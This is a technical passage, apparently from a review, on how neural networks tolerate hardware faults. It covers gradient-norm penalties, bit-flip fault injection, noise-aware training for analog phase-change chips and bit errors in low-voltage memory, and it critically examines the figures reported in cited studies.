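Flatness can even favour using fewer weights. Li and colleagues study a model with d inputs, in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights and only κ inputs matter. They train it with label noise, which is random error added to the correct answers. The resulting gradient noise has a variance proportional to the curvature, so the noise reduces the trace of the Hessian instead of the logarithm.

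Li and colleagues prove that label noise can recover the correct model from a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d, where d is the number of inputs and κ is the number of relevant ones. Without the noise, gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, κ·ln d is about 35, although the proof multiplies this by an unspecified constant. The noise helps because, in this model, the flattest solution sets the coefficients of irrelevant inputs to zero. The lasso penalty that Orvieto and colleagues derived for additive weight noise has the same effect.

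This helps with learning from few examples, but it leaves no spare capacity. The finished model relies on five coefficients, and if a fault sets one of them to zero, none of the other 995 replaces it.

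## A gradient penalty that reduced fault masking

In a study presented in 2024 and published in 2025, Bellarmino and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the size of the gradient instead of added noise. Earlier work had credited this method with robustness to Gaussian weight noise, but the trained networks showed no gain in fault tolerance when tested on simulated hardware faults. The penalty reduced the share of faults that leave every output score unchanged, while the share of critical faults hardly changed in most networks.

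### Penalising the size of the gradient

The method adds one term to the loss:

L_penalised = L + α·‖∇L‖²

Here ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared gradients over all weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If independent noise of variance s² disturbs every weight, the resulting change in the loss has variance s²·‖∇L‖² to first order. A smaller gradient therefore makes the loss less sensitive to small disturbances. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the penalty requires computing the gradient twice per step, which doubles the computation needed for training.

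The penalty comes from *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020), which showed that plain gradient descent already applies a weak form of it. Because gradient descent moves in separate steps, it follows the smooth downhill path of L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖² more closely than that of L, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. For the one-weight loss ½hw² with ηh = 0.1, a step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same stretch, the smooth path of L would multiply w by 0.905, and that of the modified loss by 0.9003.

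A larger learning rate η strengthens this built-in penalty. Barrett and Dherin trained perceptrons on MNIST at several learning rates, multiplied the trained weights by random factors, and found that the networks trained at higher rates kept their accuracy better. They also tested the explicit penalty on a two-weight model and a ResNet-18. It raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 percent, but they did not disturb the trained weights in either test. The evidence for robustness therefore comes from varying the learning rate, which also affects much else in training.

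A later paper, *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, disputes the long-held view that gradient penalties and weight noise are equivalent. In its experiments, the penalty raised accuracy in networks with GELU, a smooth activation function, and lowered it in networks with ReLU. The penalty's update multiplies the gradient by the Hessian. Because ReLU has no curvature except at its corner, the Hessian lacks a part that the method needs.

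In *Enhancing Robustness of Implicit Neural Representations Against Weight Perturbations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on networks that each store a single image or sound in their weights, and it appeared to work against small weight errors. On one photograph, it raised quality from 15.7 to 17.6 decibels (higher is better) under Gaussian weight noise, and from 18.6 to 22.5 when one weight in a thousand became zero. Training with weight noise did worse than ordinary training in both tests. The penalty also lowered the quality of an undamaged audio network by 8 decibels. The paper's derivation omits the Hessian from the penalty's gradient. Code that followed it would only take longer steps in the usual direction, so something other than the intended penalty may have produced the gain.

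The penalty gives no clear reason for a network to spread its work. In the linear networks A and B from the first section, with incoming weights a, outgoing weights b and an output error e, it equals

α·e²·Σ(a² + b²)

The sum is 2 in both networks, so the penalty is the same for one neuron as for a hundred. In both networks, the penalty becomes zero once the error reaches zero.

### One bit in 32

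Bellarmino and colleagues injected faults into weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that resembles scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent E, and 23 hold a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary values, the stored number is

±(1 + f)·2^(E − 127)

The number 0.1 is about 1.6·2⁻⁴, so E is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the number by less than a hundred-millionth. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.1, and flipping the second-highest exponent bit divides the number by 2⁶⁴, leaving almost zero. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. This turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and 1.0 into infinity, as Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) point out in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*.

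The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, and nearly all trained weights lie in that range. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh found only two exceptions in four widely used image networks. Almost every weight therefore has exactly one bit whose flip makes it enormous. Their method of protecting floating-point weights assumes that something else, such as an error-correcting code, keeps this bit intact.

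Neuron outputs vary more. If an output is 2 or more, its top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number instead of enlarging it. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that flipping the same bit could ruin accuracy for some output values and have no visible effect for others. Across a small image network, flips in the top exponent bit were still among the most likely to cause failures.

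### The fault campaign

Bellarmino and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty. The smallest, modelled on the early network LeNet, had 1.6 million weights. The others were two ResNets with 9 and 18 layers and two VGG networks with 11 and 16 layers, the largest of which had 15.3 million weights. They chose α by trial and error, because training diverged when α was too high.

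For each network, they injected about 16,640 single-bit faults, one at a time, and ran 10,000 test images with each fault. This gave some 166 million outcomes per network, which they sorted into masked, non-critical and critical. The sample size follows almost entirely from the desired precision:

n ≈ t²·p(1 − p)/e² = 2.58² × 0.25/0.01² ≈ 16,641

where t = 2.58 corresponds to 99 percent confidence, p = 0.5 is the most cautious assumption and e is a margin of error of one percentage point. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, had checked this kind of sampling against campaigns that injected every possible fault in two networks.

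The study describes its faults as stuck-at faults, but its injection procedure always flips the chosen bit. A real stuck-at fault has no effect while the bit already holds the stuck value. If a bit is equally likely to stick at 0 or 1, half of these faults have no effect for a given set of weights, and the share of critical outcomes would be half of what the study found. Such studies still often inject single bit flips in software, but Bires and colleagues note that real faults can corrupt several bits together.

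### Fewer masked faults, about as many critical ones

The main results, in percent of all outcomes, were:

| Network | Masked, ordinary | Masked, penalised | Critical, ordinary | Critical, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 82.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 50.1 | 43.5 | 2.18 | 2.29 |
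| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 25.1 | 24.7 | 2.55 | 2.53 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 17.8 | 1.6 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 95.8 | 92.8 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| VGG11, MNIST | 42.1 | 39.9 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| VGG16, MNIST | 38.2 | 32.5 | 2.36 | 2.49 |

The masked share fell in all ten comparisons, though for ResNet18 on MNIST the fall was well within the margin of error. Most of the outcomes that stopped being masked became non-critical, changing the scores but not the decision. Critical outcomes roughly doubled for LeNet on both datasets, unlike for the other networks.

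A rough calculation explains why the critical share is so similar in the other networks. A random flip has a one in 32 chance, or 3.1 percent, of hitting the top exponent bit. If the resulting enormous weight reduces a ten-class network to guessing, the guess differs from the original decision nine times in ten. That makes 2.8 percent of outcomes critical, even if no other bit matters. The reported values outside LeNet run from 2.2 to 2.9 percent. The penalty prepares a network for small disturbances, so it can't be expected to help against a weight of 10³⁷.

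The estimate is far too high for LeNet, probably because most of its weights have no effect on any given image. If the neuron that feeds a weight outputs 0, the weight has no effect, even if a fault makes it very large. On CIFAR-10, only 8.7 percent of the ordinary LeNet's outcomes were unmasked. If flips of the top exponent bit were unmasked equally often, about 0.25 percent of outcomes would be critical, not far from the reported 0.34 percent. With the penalty, the unmasked share doubled to 17.8 percent, and the critical share also doubled.

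### Penalty strength and the choice of optimiser

Weak penalties sometimes increased masking. For VGG11 on MNIST, the masked share rose from 42.1 percent without the penalty to 43.4 percent at α = 0.01 and 44.9 percent at α = 0.03, then fell to 39.9 percent at α = 0.05. ResNet9's masked share on MNIST dropped to 1.6 percent only at α = 0.05. At α = 0.03 it was 19.7 percent, higher than without the penalty. Bellarmino and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and their margin of error accounts only for the choice of faults, so the drop to 1.6 percent could be peculiar to one trained network.

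The training algorithm affected masking far more than the penalty did. The main experiments used AdaDelta, which, like Adam, adapts the step size of each weight. When Bellarmino and colleagues switched to Adam and trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 100, the masked share of the ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.8 to 90.7 percent. Its critical share fell from 2.46 to 1.12 percent, and its accuracy without faults fell from 93.5 to 90.5 percent. With Adam, the penalty lowered the masked share by only 1.6 points.

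ResNet9 trained with Adam also masked 90.8 percent of faults, but its share of critical faults stayed at 2.37 percent. Idle neurons cannot easily explain this, because they would also have hidden most flips of the top exponent bit. The figures fit better with weights so small that rounding removes the effect of flips in the other bits.

A further test, which varied the length of LeNet's training on CIFAR-10, is less reliable. The row for 50 passes without the penalty exactly repeats the main experiment's results with the penalty. The row for 30 passes without the penalty gives a higher accuracy with faults (74.35 percent) than without (72.61 percent), but faults reportedly changed only 0.38 percent of decisions, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

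### Masking and the spread of work

A network can mask fewer faults without relying more on single neurons. Suppose that one neuron out of a hundred supplies the whole output and the other 99 are silent. If a random neuron crashes, the fault is strictly masked 99 percent of the time and critical 1 percent of the time. If all hundred neurons contribute equally instead, every crash changes the output slightly, so no crash is masked, but the network is safer against crashes because none is critical.

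The comparison reverses when a fault flips the top exponent bit, because using more neurons creates more places where a single fault can ruin the output, as with the neuron in the first section that sends −1,000. LeNet showed less masking and more critical outcomes, which would fit a network that had begun to use more of its neurons. Other changes could also explain these results, such as larger signals that let small errors survive rounding. Bellarmino and colleagues did not remove neurons or count silent ones, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

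### Why a chip test needs visible faults

Masking is useful while a network is driving a car, but it makes damage to the car's chip harder to detect. Safety-critical systems run tests at regular intervals, and one way to test the chip is to feed the network known images and compare its scores with stored correct ones. This test misses strictly masked faults, which may still change decisions on later images. The more faults a network masks, the more images the test needs, and the time for testing is short.

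If every fault had the average chance of being masked on each image, a test with ten random images would miss 40 percent of faults in the ordinary LeNet on CIFAR-10 (0.913¹⁰) and 14 percent in the penalised one (0.822¹⁰). Real tests would miss more, because the chance of masking varies between faults and some stay masked on nearly every image.

Bellarmino and colleagues therefore propose keeping two sets of weights. The chip would normally run with weights trained to mask as many faults as possible, and would load weights trained with the gradient penalty when testing for faults. The test can reveal permanent damage, such as a stuck memory cell, because the same cell holds a weight from each set in turn, but it can't reveal a temporary bit flip in a working weight because loading the test weights overwrites the error. The second set also takes up storage, and the chip has to stop its normal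 work to load it and run the test.

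## Weight noise for analog chips

Bellarmino and colleagues tested rare, large errors in digital memory. Errors on an analog chip are small but affect nearly every weight, so they are closer to the kind Murray and Edwards considered in 1992. Training with weight noise is now a standard way to prepare networks for such chips. A network can learn to tolerate these errors because its signals grow relative to the noise, its loss becomes flatter, or it spreads its computation over more neurons.

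### Multiplying with currents

An analog chip stores a weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is the current the cell passes per volt. The cells form a grid called a crossbar. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the wire along each column adds up the currents. If one cell has a conductance of 10 microsiemens and receives 0.2 volts, and another has 20 microsiemens and receives 0.1 volts, each passes 2 microamperes and the column carries 4. This total is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs. Conductances can't be negative, so the chip uses two cells per weight and subtracts one current from the other.

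In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues stored weights as conductances in cells whose material conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous. Electrical pulses set the conductance by changing the size of the amorphous region. In each layer, the researchers mapped the largest weight to the highest reliable conductance, 25 microsiemens, and scaled the others in proportion.

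Programming error leaves each cell's conductance slightly off its target, and read noise makes it fluctuate between readings. Drift lowers the conductance over time. On this chip, the average conductance is proportional to t^−0.06, where t is the time since programming, so it falls by about 20 percent between 25 and 1,000 seconds.

### One step of hardware-aware training

Hardware-aware training means training a network with simulated chip errors. Joshi and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.94 microsiemens, or 3.8 percent of the largest conductance, and used the same percentage in training.

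Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.038 × 0.5 = 0.019. A weight of 0.10 might receive noise of +0.02, so the forward pass uses 0.12. The software computes the gradient from the resulting error, using the clean weights in the backward pass. If the gradient for this weight is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the software updates the clean weight from 0.10 to 0.097 and discards the noise. It then clips every weight in the layer to within two standard deviations of zero. If the standard deviation of the layer's weights is 0.2, the largest weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the standard deviation of the noise in the next step drops to 0.0152.

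The noise scales with the largest weight in the layer because the chip's errors do. Within a layer, the noise is additive, meaning that its typical size is the same for every weight. A weight of 0.05 in this layer maps to only 2.5 microsiemens, so a typical error is 38 percent of its value, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest weight.

Scaling the noise with the largest weight prevents training from reducing the noise's effect just by growing the weights. If the noise stayed fixed at 0.019, making all the weights ten times larger would make the noise ten times smaller relative to them, and a batch normalisation layer after the weights would restore the outputs to their usual size. The network would then seem robust in simulation. But the chip would map the new largest weight, 5, to the same 25 microsiemens, so the error would grow to 0.19 in units of the weights.

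One unusually large weight also raises the noise on the whole layer. Clipping removes such outliers. Without clipping, the noise could grow uncontrollably during training.

### Does the scaling spread the work?

Additive noise of a fixed size raised the loss equally in networks A and B from the first section, but noise that scales with the largest weight raises it more in network A. The weights are 1 in network A's single neuron and 0.1 in network B's hundred neurons. If the noise's standard deviation is η times the largest weight, its variance is η² in network A but only 0.01·η² in network B. The expected increase in loss is also 100 times smaller in network B, so a network that spreads its computation over many neurons would tolerate this chip's noise much better.

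Training may still not lead there. If the software treats the largest weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the weights change as they would under fixed-size noise, which favours neither network.

Clipping encourages the network to spread its output over many weights more directly than noise does. In a layer with one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so clipping cuts the large weight to 0.2 and the other weights must make up the missing output. If half of network B's neurons had two weights of −0.1 instead of 0.1, their contributions would be the same and clipping would leave the network unchanged. Any spreading in these networks might therefore come from the clipping rather than the noise.

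### Results on phase-change memory

Joshi and colleagues took a ResNet-32 that had reached 93.87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without noise and retrained it with 3.8 percent weight noise. After a simulated transfer to the chip, its accuracy was 93.7 percent. A network trained with 4-bit weights lost more than one point after the transfer, and a network with ordinary training did worst. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 trained with noise reached 71.6 percent, about 6 points more than with ordinary or 4-bit training.

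They also programmed all 361,722 weights of the ResNet-32 into real cells, without screening out defective cells. Software then ran the network with the measured conductances. Accuracy was 93.75 percent after 25 seconds, but fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds when drift was not corrected.

Training with noise that averages to zero doesn't prepare a network for weights that all shrink together. In a plain chain of 30 layers, shrinking the signal by 20 percent per layer would leave about a thousandth of it (0.8³⁰), although the shortcuts in a ResNet reduce this effect. Measuring the total current in each crossbar from time to time and rescaling the outputs kept accuracy above 92.6 percent for a day. Updating the stored means and variances in batch normalisation, using 2,600 training images, kept it above 93.5 percent. *Optimised weight programming for analogue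 memory-based deep neural networks* leaves this drift out of training because an error that depends on time is hard to include in the training loss.

Retraining mainly changed the batch normalisation parameters and left the weights close to their old values. The division of work within the network therefore probably did not change very much, although these parameters scale whole feature maps and could shift work between them. Joshi and colleagues also tried multiplicative weight noise, noise on the inputs of each layer, noise on the neurons' sums before activation, and noise on the images alone. With tuning, all four gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 after transfer to the chip, though additive weight noise preserved accuracy better over time. Multiplicative noise favours an even spread much more strongly than additive noise does, so their similar results suggest that spreading was not decisive.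 Joshi and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing neurons.

### Eleven networks on simulated crossbars

Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, extended the method to 11 networks, including image, speech and language models. Their simulated chip also limited the range of inputs and outputs, rounded them to 8 bits and added noise to each column's output. The table gives test error in percent for four of the networks, with the time since programming.

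| Network and task | Without chip errors | Ordinary, 1 hour | Noise-trained, 1 hour | Ordinary, 1 year | Noise-trained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.80 | 13.14 | 6.99 | 18.49 | 8.55 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.87 | 36.51 | 24.83 | 46.25 | 27.21 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.57 | 35.59 | 26.96 | 53.73 | 30.85 |
| RNN-T, speech | 11.80 | 12.33 | 12.36 | 12.86 | 12.78 |

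Noise training helped the image networks a great deal. It barely helped RNN-T, a recurrent network that processes speech step by step, because RNN-T already tolerated the errors present an hour after programming. On a scale from guessing to original accuracy, five of the 11 noise-trained networks stayed within 1 percent of their original accuracy after an hour.

The ordinary networks in this comparison also had 1,000 training batches to adjust their digital scale factors and batch normalisation statistics to the chip, with their analog weights frozen. This was not enough for the image networks, so changes to the weights may matter even though Joshi and colleagues found that the weights hardly moved.

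Rasch and colleagues also found that the weights in the crossbars had fewer extreme values after hardware-aware training. This gives typical weights a larger share of the conductance range, so the currents are larger relative to errors of a fixed size. For example, if a layer has many weights of 0.1 and one of 1, and the range goes up to 25 microsiemens, the small weights map to only 2.5. Without the outlier, they could map to 25. Part of the improvement came from giving each column its own scale factor rather than from noise.

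Signal size also mattered when Rasch and colleagues increased one kind of error at a time until the average error of a crossbar's output rose from 15 to 20 percent. Noise on the inputs or outputs did much more harm than errors in the weights. A weight error has no effect when its input is zero, but output noise remains however weak the signal is.

In the same study, even the least robust network tolerated 0.42 percent of cells stuck at zero, and some recurrent networks tolerated 3 to 4 percent. But in some large image networks, having as few as 0.05 percent of cells stuck at the maximum or at random values noticeably reduced accuracy. As in the first section, networks tolerate a missing contribution more easily than a large wrong one. Rasch and colleagues report these limits only for noise-trained networks, so we can't tell how much of the tolerance came from the noise.

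### Noise in one layer at a time

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, looked more closely at how networks adapt. They trained the network with noise added to one layer's outputs, then repeated this for each layer. They chose this activation noise because errors in the weights and in the arithmetic both end up in a layer's outputs. They measured tolerance by the midpoint noise level, the standard deviation at which accuracy falls halfway from its maximum to the level of random guessing.

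They first added noise to all layers at once. For additive noise on CIFAR-10, the midpoint levels were:

| Network | Batch normalisation | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | No | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| Perceptron | Yes | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| LeNet-5 | No | 0.25 | 1.62 |
| LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.20 | 1.95 |

Noisy training raised tolerance in every case, but the tolerance levels are in the same units as the neurons' outputs. A network with larger outputs can therefore reach a higher level without changing how it distributes computation across its neurons.

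In layer-by-layer tests, Borras and colleagues compared networks whose weights could grow freely with networks whose weights had to stay between −1 and 1. In a LeNet-5 with batch normalisation, the average weight in the free networks was 13 to 51 times as large, depending on the layer, and the free networks tolerated more noise. If larger weights raise a layer's output from 1 to 30 while the noise stays at 1, batch normalisation divides both by 30, which returns the signal to 1 and reduces the noise to about 0.03.

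Without batch normalisation, the average weights were between 0.6 and 1.7 times those of the networks with limited weights, and limiting the weights made almost no difference to tolerance. Noisy training still helped, so growing weights cannot be the whole explanation. It could still have helped by making signals larger, since a layer with many inputs can produce a large output from small weights that all push in the same direction. Borras and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the loss or remove neurons, so noisy training could also have found a flatter region of the loss or spread the computation across more neurons.

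A real chip can only output signals within a limited range. Rasch and colleagues include this limit in their simulated crossbars by clipping outputs to a fixed range. A network that tolerates noise in a simulation without this limit by making its outputs 30 times larger would lose much of that advantage if its outputs were clipped.

### A code made of zeros and large numbers

Larger weights don't reduce the effect of multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with the signal. Yet some layers of a LeNet-5 with batch normalisation tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰, which multiplied their outputs by random numbers in the billions, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 points.

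These layers had learned to produce outputs in two clusters, one near zero and one far from it. Zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so the clusters stay distinct even though the noise scrambles the exact values. Borras and colleagues tested this by replacing all the values in each cluster at the noisy layer with a single number, and accuracy hardly changed. The last layers could not use this code, probably because no batch normalisation followed to help decode it. The midpoint level therefore stayed below 1 for all networks when every layer had multiplicative noise at once.

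The code doesn't necessarily require several neurons to carry the same information. The noise gives a nonzero output a random sign, so ReLU sets the output to zero half the time. If ten neurons carried the same information, ReLU would zero all ten only about once in a thousand times. But the next layer could also recover the information from one neuron, using one unit that responds to positive values and another that responds to negative ones.

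The code also doesn't protect against a crashed neuron. A crash sets the neuron's output to zero, so the next layer receives the same input as when a working neuron outputs zero. Training with such strong noise doesn't prepare the network for crashes either, because the random factor has only about a one in ten billion chance of lying between −1 and 1. A network can therefore tolerate almost unlimited multiplicative noise in one layer and still depend on every neuron in it.

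When a layer has both kinds of noise, the network can keep high accuracy if the multiplicative noise comes first, even with additive noise up to about ten times as strong. If strong additive noise comes first, it turns the zeros into random numbers before the multiplication, and accuracy falls to chance.

Running a layer N times and averaging the results reduces the noise by a factor of √N, without retraining. The layer-by-layer results can also help decide which layers to run more often. For a noisy MNIST perceptron without batch normalisation, running every layer twice gave 68.2 percent accuracy. Borras and colleagues raised this to 87.1 percent by giving the sensitive layers more runs while keeping the total the same.

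### Batch normalisation helps and harms

Batch normalisation makes ordinarily trained networks less tolerant of weight noise. Fagbohungbe and Qian (2022), in *Effect of Batch Normalization on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models*, trained four ResNets and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. Accuracy fell further in networks with batch normalisation, and the drop grew with the number of batch normalisation layers.

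Borras and colleagues' data also show that ordinary networks had a lower midpoint level with batch normalisation than without it, for both additive and multiplicative noise, in all ten combinations of network and dataset. Batch normalisation keeps outputs small, which may explain part of the difference for additive noise but can't explain it for multiplicative noise, which scales with the outputs. In networks trained with additive noise, batch normalisation raised the midpoint level in all four LeNet-5 comparisons and lowered it in the other six.

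Fagbohungbe and Qian suggest that batch normalisation makes a network less robust by reducing the random variation in gradients during training. A simpler explanation is that noise makes the stored statistics inaccurate. After training, batch normalisation usually subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, but noise changes the true values. Joshi and colleagues restored accuracy by updating these statistics, which supports this explanation, at least for drift and noise on a chip.

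Batch normalisation reduced the damage from removing neurons in tests by Morcos and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. If the same networks can also be more sensitive to weight noise, then tolerance of one kind of fault is a poor guide to tolerance of the other. However, the removal and noise experiments used different networks and settings, and nobody appears to have measured both effects in the same ones.

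### Training for noise that changes

The noise on an analog chip changes with temperature and age, and differs between copies of the same chip. In his doctoral thesis, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) calls noisy training the most effective of the methods compared, but only when the noise in training matches the noise in use.

*Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) found that a LeNet-5 trained with activation noise of standard deviation 1.0 did best at that noise level and worse as the noise moved away from it. In networks with batch normalisation, the stored statistics could contribute to this. If a signal and its noise each have a variance of 1 during training, the network learns to divide by √2. It still does so when the noise is removed, which makes the signal 29 percent too small.

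Their remedy is to vary the strength of the noise during training. For each image, the software draws a strength from a normal distribution:

σ_image ~ N(α·σ_ref, θ²)

Here σ_ref is the noise measured on the chip, α shifts the average and θ sets the spread. The software then draws separate noise of strength σ_image for every neuron's output. On CIFAR-10, the best settings were α = 0.45 and θ of roughly 0.4·σ_ref, which made the network most robust overall without making it less accurate at σ_ref than ordinary noisy training did.

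Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and took the area under the curve. They divided it by the area for an assumed upper bound, which comes from training a separate network for each noise level. Their main results, from 72.3 to 97.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5 to 89.9 percent on Tiny ImageNet, are percentages of that bound, not accuracies.

The gain depends on the reference level. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score rose only from 48.1 to 51.8 percent at σ_ref = 0.3, but from 58.6 to 86.5 percent at 0.5. Ordinary training with stronger fixed noise also helps on this measure. It scored 84.7 percent at a noise level of 1.9, though it presumably loses accuracy when the chip has little noise.

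The method does more than change the average amount of noise. At σ_ref = 1.1, θ was 0.45, so the average squared strength was (0.45 × 1.1)² + 0.45², or about 0.45. Ordinary noise of 0.7 has a slightly larger squared strength, 0.49, but scored 65.0 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for the variable noise. The formula for small noise depends only on this average, so it predicts no advantage. The benefit must come from effects of larger disturbances that the formula leaves out.

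In a separate test with LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary noisy training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights surrounded by a region of low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation improved noise tolerance, but less than training with 4-bit numbers did, and noisy training improved it most. Training with the noise itself therefore seems to help more than a flatter loss does. The comparison is not entirely fair, because sharpness-aware minimisation disturbs the weights, while the test disturbed the neurons' outputs. Wang and colleagues did not measure signal size or remove neurons, so the cause of the better tolerance is still unclear.

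### Errors that training can and cannot compensate

In a May 2026 study, Fang and Wang asked which chip errors hardware-aware training can handle at all. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a simulated chip with several kinds of error at once, including 10 percent of its cells stuck. Without compensation, accuracy was 35.77 percent. They then varied one kind of error at a time and kept the others at their starting values.

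| Error | Effect on the calculation | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Read noise | Adds a random number to each weight | Compensated |
| Variability and drift | Multiplies each weight by a factor | Compensated |
| Simple voltage loss | Shrinks inputs by a factor that depends on average activity | Compensated |
| Stuck cells | Fixes some weights at one value | Compensated if enough working weights remain |
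| Detailed voltage loss | Makes each error depend on many weights and inputs together | Failed |
| Rounding of outputs | Replaces each output by the nearest step | Failed without a substitute gradient |

Wire resistance causes voltage loss, so cells far from the source receive less voltage. In the simple model, the error is close to a common scale factor. In the detailed model, every current affects the voltage at other cells, and the gradients varied so much from step to step that training collapsed. Rasch and colleagues included voltage loss successfully, but their model also used average currents.

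Training with rounded outputs fails because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The common remedy is to round in the forward calculation but compute the gradient as if no rounding had happened. At moderate precision, this brought no benefit. Accuracy with rounded outputs was 89.28 percent when training included rounding and 89.36 percent when it did not. At 2 bits on CIFAR-100, training collapsed even with this remedy.

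Fang and Wang conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its size. Training works if the gradients under the error still point in a useful direction on average, don't vary too much and don't vanish. These conditions explain whether a network can learn to compensate for the error, but not what it learns. They did not measure signal size, the curvature of the loss or the effect of removing neurons. They tested one design on small images and do not claim that the same limits hold elsewhere.

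Their treatment of stuck cells comes closest to the idea of spreading work. They consider replacing one weight w by the average of r copies, each of which fails with probability p and then has an error of αw. The variance of the average is

p(1 − p)·(αw)²/r

so more copies make the result less erratic. Their estimate of the copies needed uses only this variance. But the average error, p·α·w, doesn't depend on r. If 10 percent of cells are stuck at zero, the combined weight is on average 10 percent too small, whether it has two copies or two hundred. The network also has to learn to correct this shift, for instance by making its weights about 11 percent larger.

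The stuck-cell result also may not show that the network tolerates faults in unknown places. Fang and Wang's algorithm draws new errors at every training step, which would prepare a network for such faults, but in explaining the result they describe certain weights as permanently frozen while the rest adapt. If the same cells stayed stuck throughout training and testing, the network could have learned to work around those cells and might still fail when a different one breaks.

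## Random bit errors in digital memory

Unlike an analog chip, digital memory running at a reduced voltage leaves most weights exact but changes a few by a large amount. Engineers could prevent these errors by raising the voltage, but some keep it low to save energy and instead train the network to tolerate the errors.

### Why designers accept errors

A circuit's switching power varies with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 16 percent saves about 30 percent of that power. As the voltage falls, small manufacturing differences cause some memory cells to fail sooner than others. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, show measurements from 32 memory arrays in which the bit error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops below the lowest error-free level. Tolerating a 1 percent error rate saves roughly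 30 percent of the energy per memory access. The saving depends on the hardware. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) cites a 71.6 percent saving in dynamic power for a different memory at the same error rate.

These figures cover only the memory. *Training Modern Deep Neural Networks for Memory-Fault Robustness* (Boukli Hacene, Leduc-Primeau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that memory accesses use 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy, even when all the data fit on the chip. By that estimate, a 30 percent saving on memory energy would cut the chip's total energy use by 9 to 18 percent.

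Standard error-correcting codes can't fully repair memory with a bit error rate of 1 percent, because they can't correct more than one wrong bit per word. At that rate, 13.5 percent of 64-bit words contain two or more wrong bits.

On a given chip, mostly the same weak cells fail each time, and lowering the voltage further adds new failures to the old ones. The pattern differs from chip to chip. An engineer can therefore measure each chip and train a network for its particular errors, or train one network to tolerate errors in any position.

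### One weight, eight possible errors

Suppose the weights in a layer range from −1.27 to 1.27 and the chip stores each as an 8-bit signed integer that counts steps of 0.01. A weight of 0.10 becomes the integer 10, or 00001010 in binary. The first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Bit that flips | New integer | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.11 | +0.01 |
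| 2 | 8 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 16 | 26 | 0.26 | +0.16 |
| 32 | 42 | 0.42 | +0.32 |
| 64 | 74 | 0.74 | +0.64 |
| −128 | −118 | −1.18 | −1.28 |

If each bit flips with probability 0.01, about 92 percent of weights stay unchanged. The average squared change is 0.0218, and three quarters of it comes from the top bit. Flipping that bit changes a weight by 1.28, and this happens to one weight in a hundred. Gaussian noise with the same average squared change has a standard deviation of about 0.15. It would disturb every weight, but a change of 1.28 would be almost nine standard deviations and would practically never occur. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives expected squared errors like these for different number formats and studies how they combine across wide, sparse and deep networks.

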